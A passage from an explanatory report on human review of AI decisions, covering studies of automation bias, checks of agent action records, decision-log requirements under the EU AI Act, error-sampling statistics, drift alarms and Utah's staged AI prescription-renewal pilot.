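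The published counts also make it possible to treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI. The AI was wrong in 48 of the cases where the physicians had started out right and, by subtraction, in 44 of those where they had started out wrong, for a total of 92 errors (12.5%). The physicians ended up right in 31 of these 92 cases, so c was 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so f was 10%. The final error rate was 17.4%, well below the 29.2% of the physicians alone but above the AI's 12.5%. At these rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

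The physicians in this study answered exam-style questions without a patient in front of them, and the researchers told them not to use textbooks or ask colleagues, so the task differed from reviewing an AI's output in a clinic. But a hospital that gives its doctors the final say should measure both whether doctors do better with the AI than without it and whether the AI does better with doctors than alone, because in this study only the first was true.

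Results also depend on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Studies of online workers may therefore exaggerate automation bias, though Chanda and colleagues' physicians worked in dermatology and still showed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took more effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Even competent reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors if the override button opens a long form.

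### Reviewing a system that discriminates

Some errors are hard to see in any single case. If a hiring tool marks women down slightly, each of its recommendations may look reasonable to the person who reviews it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether professionals correct this kind of bias.

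The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person had done. Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some chose alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

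The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Even this weak influence changed who was selected. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men instead. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

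Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because people so often rejected advice that would have paid off. The label fits the low rate of agreement, but reviewers can reject most of an AI's advice and still absorb its prejudice, in this case the generic AI's bias against women. Frequent overrides are therefore no evidence that reviewers are correcting discrimination. The stakes were only a few euros, and a real employer might take more care. However, the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

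To test for discrimination, an organisation can prepare pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, give the two versions to different reviewers, and compare the final decisions. It should do this both with and without the AI's advice, to distinguish the AI's bias from the reviewers' own.

### Whether people improve on a good system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the survey mentioned earlier, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

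Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. An organisation that adopts AI because it outperforms the staff therefore faces the problem Bainbridge described.

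Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. An organisation that compares its reviewers only with unaided staff also leaves out the AI working alone, and will probably conclude that review works. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI did not always outperform the AI alone.

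Changing the AI's design can narrow the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and criticise both. An earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified model had found no significant benefit to doctors. Doctors who saw the modified AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it, so the trial offers no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers or made them much worse.

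*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies for mostly using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, a limitation that applies to most of this research. In the hiring experiment and in Chanda and colleagues' study, people also had no facts about the case that the AI lacked. Some reviewers do have such facts, so the experiments probably understate what those reviewers can achieve.

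### Checking the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching websites and combining what they find, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Developers usually give the reviewer a record of the agent's actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in such records. They ran three studies, each with 12 people who were familiar with agents.

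In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer. An agent that collects evidence for benefit claims could likewise estimate a missing month of income, and a reviewer who noticed would still have to find the real figure.

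For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways of presenting the record. People recognized wrong outputs 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

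The third study tested an improved version of the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Reviewers' speed and confidence were therefore poor measures of whether the new version made them more accurate.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents tested and examined the agents' work, but not in ways that could reveal a hidden defect in the code. Records of how much reviewers do therefore can't replace measuring the share of errors they catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human working with a team of AI agents detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of certain agents' errors in three experiments. The agents often corrected themselves and each other, so these rates are less worrying than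 they sound. The human checked whether the results made physical sense, while the agents found faults in code and logs.

### Comparing the remedies

If reviewers do badly, most organisations will want to improve their performance before giving up on review. Some remedies have more evidence behind them than others, and several can raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose a remedy makes reviewers more suspicious, so that the catch rate rises from 60% to 70% and the false override rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the error rate after review would rise from 1.78% to 2.07%, which is worse than no review. Each remedy therefore needs to be tested for its effect on both rates.

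**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** There is disappointingly little evidence that reviewers are harder to sway once they have formed their own view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, whether doctors saw the AI's answer before or after deciding made no significant difference to their overall score, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That may be because the AI was usually right, so its influence usually helped. Everett and colleagues did not report how many of the AI's errors doctors caught in each order. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all decided first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that conflicted with a wrong one from the AI.

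When reviewers decide first, their answers can also bias the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the AI had not been given them. An organisation can prevent this by running the AI before anyone enters an opinion. The remaining drawback is the work involved, since a person has to go through every case in full. That work is worthwhile where people have a claim to a human decision. Elsewhere, it is worth doing on a sample of cases to see how often the AI changes a reviewer's mind.

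Reviewers need enough time to read what they are checking. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. But once reviewers have enough time to do the job, extra time helps less than one might hope. When Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images, experts gave up right answers for wrong ones about as often with the limit as without it, although with it they relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. More time also can't help reviewers who are looking at the wrong evidence, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were.

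**Planted errors.** Putting known errors into the ordinary queue measures how well reviewers catch them and may also keep reviewers alert. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The case for using planted errors as a measurement is strong, but none of the experiments described here tested whether they improve the review of AI decisions, so the case for using them as a remedy rests on analogy. Planted errors fail if reviewers learn to recognise them. They can also raise f, because people who expect traps may start to reject sound outputs. They show only whether reviewers catch errors that the organisation already knows about.

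EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, clear guidelines on when to override, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test these measures. It did include a warning about discrimination, but people still followed the generic AI no less than the fair one. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's flawed suggestions lowered doctors' accuracy even though they had been trained in AI literacy. General training about AI therefore looks weak. Training on the specific system's past mistakes, with feedback after each case, is more promising because reviewers learn where to look, but it goes out of date when an update changes the mistakes.

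Many vendors offer AI explanations as an aid to review, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made no significant difference to whether people and AI did better together than apart. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they may benefit when the AI is right and still believe a good explanation of a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

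**Sending only uncertain cases to people.** The arithmetic is better for this option than for the other four. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 100 cases as uncertain, which contain 12 of the errors. Reviewers with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 1% would correct about seven of those 12 and wrongly change about one correct output, leaving roughly 14 errors. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases, they would leave about 18 errors and do ten times the work. The AI's error rate in the other 900 cases is only 0.9%, which is below the reviewers' break-even point, so reviewing those cases would add more errors than it removed.

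Experiments support dividing the work between people and AI less firmly than the arithmetic does. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work had better results, but the analysis was exploratory and covered any division of labour, such as giving each a different part of the task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had divided a task in advance, too few for a firm result. The cases left to people are also likely to be hard. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors among the 100 uncertain cases and wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs, they correct about five errors and add more than four. Paying reviewers more may not be enough to fix this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve people's overall results on the cases left to them, though it seemed to help on those the AI had got wrong.

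This remedy catches none of the errors the AI makes with high confidence. The benefits system with the payslip fault may assign high confidence to its misreadings, in which case they would not be sent to a reviewer. An organisation that uses this approach therefore has to test how many errors fall outside the uncertain group, and keep checking a random sample of the confident cases. The AI's confidence will also not satisfy a claimant who wants a person to decide.

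On present evidence, an organisation short of reviewers should start by sending them the uncertain cases, with enough time to read each file and an override that takes no more effort than approval. It should plant errors to test how well review works, and repeat the test after every update, since a better AI lowers e and may make different mistakes. If review still adds more errors than it removes, the organisation should stop using it to catch errors. Reviewers can keep looking for faults in random samples, as long as a colleague confirms each disagreement before anyone changes a decision. If review has failed the test and the AI's error rate is unacceptable without it, the authoriser should withhold permission.

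## Keeping records and watching performance over time

Planted errors show how reviewers perform on cases whose answers the organisation already knows. In real cases, the answers come later or never. The organisation can learn from the answers it does get only if it keeps a decision log, a stored record of what went into each decision and what people did with it. Staff use single entries to explain a decision to the person it affected. An authoriser uses the whole log to check whether the system still works as well as it did when she approved it.

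### What a decision log must hold

A log entry is complete if an official who had no part in the case could use it to work out why this person got this decision, and to run the case again. The entry therefore has to record the input values the system actually used. If it only points to the main database and staff later correct a salary there, the log will no longer show the original mistake.

For the system version, a log entry should record more than the model's name. A lender that raises its cut-off from a 10% to a 12% chance of default changes who gets a loan without changing the model, so the entry should include the cut-off. For a language model, it should also include the instructions and any documents the model retrieved. The same input can still produce a different answer on another day, so the log should store the output too.

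The reviewer's part of the record is the easiest to leave out. An entry that says only "approved" looks the same whether the reviewer read the whole file or clicked without reading it. Here is a completed entry for an invented loan refusal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417; 3 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Inputs | Requests €8,000 over 36 months. Income €1,240 a month, which software read from a payslip. Existing repayments €310 a month. No missed payments. Copies of documents attached |
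| System version | Credit model 4.2; payslip reader 1.9; cut-off for refusal: 10% chance of default |
| Output | 14% chance of default; recommends refusal |
| Stated confidence | 97% that the payslip reading is correct |
| What the reviewer saw | Summary screen with the score and its main reason, "low income". Did not open the payslip |
| What the reviewer did | Approved the refusal; typed "income too low" |
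| Time taken | 48 seconds |
| Later outcome | Applicant contested the refusal on 24 March. The payslip says €2,140. With that income, the same version gives 6%. Lender granted the loan on 27 March; borrower had made all eight payments by 30 November |

A complaints officer can see from this entry that the error came from the payslip reader, not the credit model. The reviewer could not have seen the mistake on her summary screen, and the stated confidence of 97% would have kept the case out of any queue for uncertain readings. The officer can then search the log for other applicants whose payslips have the same layout, including those who never complained. If the lender had stored only the score and the reviewer's approval, the refusal would have looked correct, because 14% is above the cut-off.

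Some fields are less reliable than others. A reviewer may type anything just to close the form, and a file open for 48 seconds wasn't necessarily being read the whole time. Nobody should be able to alter an entry after it is made. Later information should go on a new, dated line, as the outcome does in the example.

AI agents need longer records because a decision may pass through several agents. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents. If one agent estimates a claimant's missing month of income and passes the figure on, the entry should mark it as an estimate. Otherwise the next agent and the reviewer will probably treat it as a fact.

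### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to helping the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

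There is no such list for loans or benefits. A bank's system could probably satisfy Article 12 without recording what the reviewer looked at or how long the review took, so an authoriser who wants that information logged has to require it in the contract. Datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must also describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider must give the authorities access to the logs on request.

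Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period, and banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. In the loan example, six months would have covered the complaint but not the 36 months of repayments. A parole board may wait years to learn whether a release was a mistake. For most high-stakes decisions, the system's purpose therefore matters more than the six-month minimum when deciding how long to keep logs.

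Monitoring a system is a separate duty from keeping its logs. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The provider has a broader duty, which the European Commission's *Article 72* calls post-market monitoring. It must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan.

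A provider can't know whether a borrower repaid or its system missed a bleed on a scan unless the deployer passes that information on. The contract should therefore state which outcomes the deployer will report and how often.

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 start with the other postponed rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. It is less clear when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones parts of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly treats the duty as already in force for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the Act exempts most systems already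 on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The duty therefore seems to have little practical effect yet, although a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that without legal advice. A benefits agency can't use the exemption indefinitely, because high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

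Most of the technical standards meant to detail these duties don't exist yet. They matter because the law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has listed in its Official Journal. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act, on quality management for providers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the rest as still in development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

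CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a companion standard on human oversight as also in development. The logging draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

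VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard, under which a system makes a log entry during routine operation, when an automated check runs, and when a person intervenes. Each entry records the time, any error and how the system handled it, and, where privacy allows, the user's identity. Such a log would capture overrides, but it might not capture a reviewer who opens a case and moves on without acting. Nominal review consists largely of such cases. An authoriser can use the drafts as a checklist when buying a system, but following them brings no presumption of compliance.

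### How cars record who was in control

Cars offer a more mature example. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have had to carry an event data recorder, which, much like an aircraft's black box, stores speed, braking and similar data for the few seconds around a crash. Investigators can use this data to tell what the car did, but if the car can drive itself, they also need to know whether a person or the system was driving.

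UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to have a second recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Without these records, the manufacturer and the driver could each blame the other. They correspond to the fields in a decision log that separate the AI's output from the reviewer's action.

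Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires the car to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. These data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Under the AI Act, six months is the minimum. Deleting early protects drivers' privacy with little risk of losing records someone needs, because everyone involved in a crash knows about it at once. An agency can't copy this rule, because a wrongly refused claimant may not find out for a year that the agency misread her payslip.

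Crash recorders also save data only when something triggers them, so investigators can use the data to explain an accident but not to measure how often the system drives badly without crashing. An agency should not log only contested refusals, because it could not tell from those what share of all its refusals were wrong.

### How much a clean sample proves

An organisation can estimate that share by drawing cases at random from the log and having someone check each one thoroughly. If the checkers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can miss rare errors.

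If the true rate is p, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an organisation that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with an error rate above 1% would pass such a check less than 5% of the time. A manager who checks 30 files and finds nothing wrong has ruled out only error rates above roughly 10%.

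The same equation gives the number of reviews needed to find a rare error. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases (p = 0.001), reviewers need to check 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes a file, that takes about 500 hours. Few organisations will do this every month, so most must either find rare errors slowly or look for them in a more targeted way.

A sample that contains errors still gives an upper limit on the true error rate. The limit rises from 3 ÷ n with no errors to about 4.7 ÷ n with one and about 6.3 ÷ n with two. One error in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

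The rule assumes that the checkers notice every error they see, which the tests of reviewers give little reason to expect. If they notice only a share c, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (c × n)

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, and they need to review 5,000 cases to find an error that occurs once in 1,000. Having two people check each file independently raises the catch rate but doubles the work.

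A sample with no errors overall can also hide a problem in a small group. If only 15 of the 300 cases concern people with foreign payslips, the upper limit on that group's error rate is about 18%. The count also restarts after an update, because cases the old version decided provide little evidence of how the new one performs.

The EDPS's TechDispatch (2025) on human oversight suggests checking more of the high-risk or low-confidence cases. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the sample no longer represents all decisions, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. The simplest solution is to keep two samples, a random one to estimate the error rate and a targeted one to find faults.

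### Setting an alarm for drift

A random sample describes the system only for the period it covers. Performance can drift later, when a hospital buys a new scanner or an economic downturn changes who applies for loans. In most services, outcomes take too long to arrive, so organisations watch quicker signs, such as how often reviewers override the AI. That rate varies by chance from month to month, so it is hard to tell when a change is too large to be chance.

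Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s by setting limits around the usual value. Suppose reviewers usually override 9% of outputs and review 400 cases a month. The standard error, which measures how far a month's rate typically strays from 9% by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0143

or 1.43 percentage points. Limits three standard errors away from the usual rate are

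9% + 3 × 1.43% ≈ 13.3%

9% − 3 × 1.43% ≈ 4.7%

In a normal month, reviewers override about 36 cases. The alarm goes off if they override 54 or more, or 18 or fewer. If nothing has changed, it goes off in only about 3 months out of 1,000, so an alarm nearly always deserves an investigation. An organisation with fifty such charts, for different offices or groups of patients, should still expect one or two false alarms a year.

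Limits that produce so few false alarms are slow to detect real changes. If the true override rate rises from 9% to 12%, the chance that the alarm goes off in any given month is only about 20%, so the problem may continue for five months or so before it does. Setting the limits at two standard errors lowers the upper limit to 11.9% and raises the monthly chance of catching the same rise to slightly more than half, but a single chart then gives a false alarm roughly every two years. It makes sense to have someone read a few dozen files when the rate crosses this inner limit, and to start a formal investigation when it crosses the outer one.

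The usual rate should come from a period when the organisation knows the system performed acceptably, and it should stay fixed until somebody decides to change it. If a computer recalculates the rate every month from the previous twelve months, a slow decline will shift the limits too and may never set off the alarm.

Besides overrides, it is worth plotting changes in the inputs, such as more applications with missing fields, and the number of alerts. A shift in the inputs or a jump in alerts can give warning before any decision goes wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an example in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert because the arrival of Covid-19 had changed its patients, and the same model was now producing many spurious alerts.

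### Why fewer overrides can be bad news

Reviewers may override a system less often because it is making fewer mistakes or because they are letting more of them through. A fall in overrides is easy to welcome, whereas a rise usually gets attention because it means more work and disagreement.

The override rate combines the errors that reviewers correct with the right outputs that they spoil:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

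The table works out two changes that start from the same position.

| | Before | The system improves | Reviewers pay less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (c) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False override rate (f) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Override rate** | 8.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| **Errors left after review** | 2.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

The two override rates are almost identical, but more than three times as many errors reach people in the last column. Both rates are also just above the lower limit of 4.7%, so in more than half of all months the alarm would not sound. An organisation that monitored only overrides could easily report the last column to its board as an improvement.

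Planted errors help distinguish an improved system from less attentive reviewers, because they directly measure c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers still catch 80% of the planted errors, the system has probably improved. A fresh random sample also helps distinguish the two by measuring the errors left after review. The review times in the log are weaker evidence. A drop from six minutes a case to one suggests less attention, but reviewers also get faster with practice, and some will keep a file open longer if they know that someone is timing them.

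This ambiguity is a problem in real audits. TechDispatch cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. To find out whether the officers were still judging for themselves, the auditors would need to know what the officers did when the system was wrong.

### Two medical systems after release

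A drift alarm compares a system with its own past, so it can't detect one that was poor from the start. The best-known example of such a system is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a large American supplier of hospital record software, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a thorough check of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

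Epic had reported that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from others with a score of 0.76 to 0.83. This score is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk rating than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the score was 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

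Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced missed cases or false alerts, but not both, since the score of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. The objection does support checking a model locally before launch. The researchers could do their analysis only because the hospital had stored the model's scores for each patient with their times and could link them to later diagnoses. Any hospital with the same records could have found the problem in the first year of use.

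More recent monitoring of this kind had a better result. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women through ordinary breast screening at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each scan and could choose to use AI software. The software labelled some scans as normal and raised a warning if a radiologist had passed a scan it rated highly suspicious.

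With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Because the radiologists decided when to use the software, the two groups of women may have differed, and the researchers could correct only for differences they had measured. Records of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed are more informative than these averages. The software's warnings led radiologists to diagnose 204 cancers they had initially passed over. The screening programme also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had labelled normal, because a radiologist had sent them for further evaluation anyway.

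Each side caught some of the other's mistakes, but these counts don't include cancers that both missed. Those are found only at a woman's next screening, or earlier if she develops symptoms, and the researchers did not yet have that information.

### Outcomes nobody observes

In breast screening, the missing outcomes become known late, but many other decisions prevent the outcome from ever being observed. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, no one can observe whether the borrower would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*.

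The missing data also bias the record, because the visible errors are all of one kind. A parole board hears about every released prisoner who commits a new crime, but it can't learn which of the prisoners it kept in would have lived peacefully if released. A board that learns only from visible mistakes will become stricter over time, and its records will appear to support this. Retraining an AI system on the same records can have the same effect.

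Lenders have the most direct remedy. They can accept a few applicants at random from those the system would refuse. Suppose the system refuses 2,000 people and puts their average chance of default at 20%. The lender lends to 100 of them, chosen at random, and six default. Allowing for chance, the true rate among all 2,000 is probably below 13%, so the system overestimates their risk and the lender is turning away good customers. The test costs at most six unpaid loans. Making the loans smaller would save money but bias the result, because a small loan is easier to repay.

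An experiment that released prisoners at random would be indefensible, but differences in leniency between judges can take its place when cases reach them more or less at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. It then simulates an algorithm detaining those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If the people the algorithm would still release committed fewer crimes than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm chose better. The method doesn't work for people whom even the most lenient judge would have detained, because nobody knows what they would have done if released.

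Where neither approach works, an agency can ask experienced officials to review a random sample of refused cases without telling them the AI's answer. This catches errors such as misread payslips and overlooked documents. It is less useful for checking forecasts, because the officials would also be guessing what the person would have done, and they may share the system's biases.

Some outcomes are misleading even when the organisation observes them. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. The log should include what staff did in response, so that an analyst doesn't count a success as an error.

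### Privacy, cost and unread logs

A complete decision log holds detailed information on everyone the system has judged, including payslips, scans and sometimes criminal records. A thief or a curious employee would find all of it in one place. Recording less would protect people, but without the payslip, the error in the loan example would have been impossible to find. It is better to store documents separately from the scores and replace names with codes in the copy that analysts use. Staff should have to record a reason for linking the documents to the scores.

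Retention involves the same conflict. An agency can delete most documents once the time for complaints has passed, while keeping the scores, versions and outcomes for longer in a form that doesn't identify anyone. It can't reopen individual cases after that, so it should search for known faults before it deletes anything. Reviewers have a privacy interest too, since managers can easily use a log that times their every click to set productivity targets. This will encourage the quick approvals that the log should help managers detect.

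Staff time usually costs more than storage. People have to check samples, follow up on outcomes and investigate alarms, and the same staff who review live decisions must spend the 500 hours needed to find an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Where money is short, it makes sense to log every decision but read only a sample, because staff can read a stored entry later if someone complains but can't recreate one that was never stored. The sample size should depend on how much a missed error would harm the people affected.

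The most common failure may be neglect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping records but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs. Paying for storage can make this harder to notice, because the organisation appears to have records until it needs to retrieve one.

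An authoriser can easily check whether the log is complete and whether anyone uses it. She can pick a random refusal from five months ago and ask the staff to reconstruct it by the end of the day, including what the reviewer saw. She can also ask for the last change anyone made to the system or the review process because of something in the log. If nobody can name one after a year and thousands of decisions, either the system works very well or nobody is reading the log.

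## Extending the AI's authority in stages

An organisation with good records may want to use them to let its AI system do more with less review. A common plan starts with a person approving every decision, then lets decisions take effect before anyone checks them, and ends with checks on only a sample. These stages limit how many people a bad system can harm while little is known about it. But each new stage removes some of the review that supplied the evidence, so the organisation reviews the smallest share of decisions once the system has the most authority.

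### Utah's three phases

In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic launched a service in Utah in which an AI chatbot renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the final agreement, which the office, the company and the state's licensing division signed in October 2025.

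A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system checks a national record of prescriptions, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The agreement sets out three phases.

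| Phase | Cases | What doctors review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between doctors and AI; technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

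In phase one, doctors can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the pills. From phase two, they may discover one too late to do that. Pharmacists remain a partial safeguard, because Doctronic must label every AI renewal and pharmacists can refer any of these renewals to a doctor.

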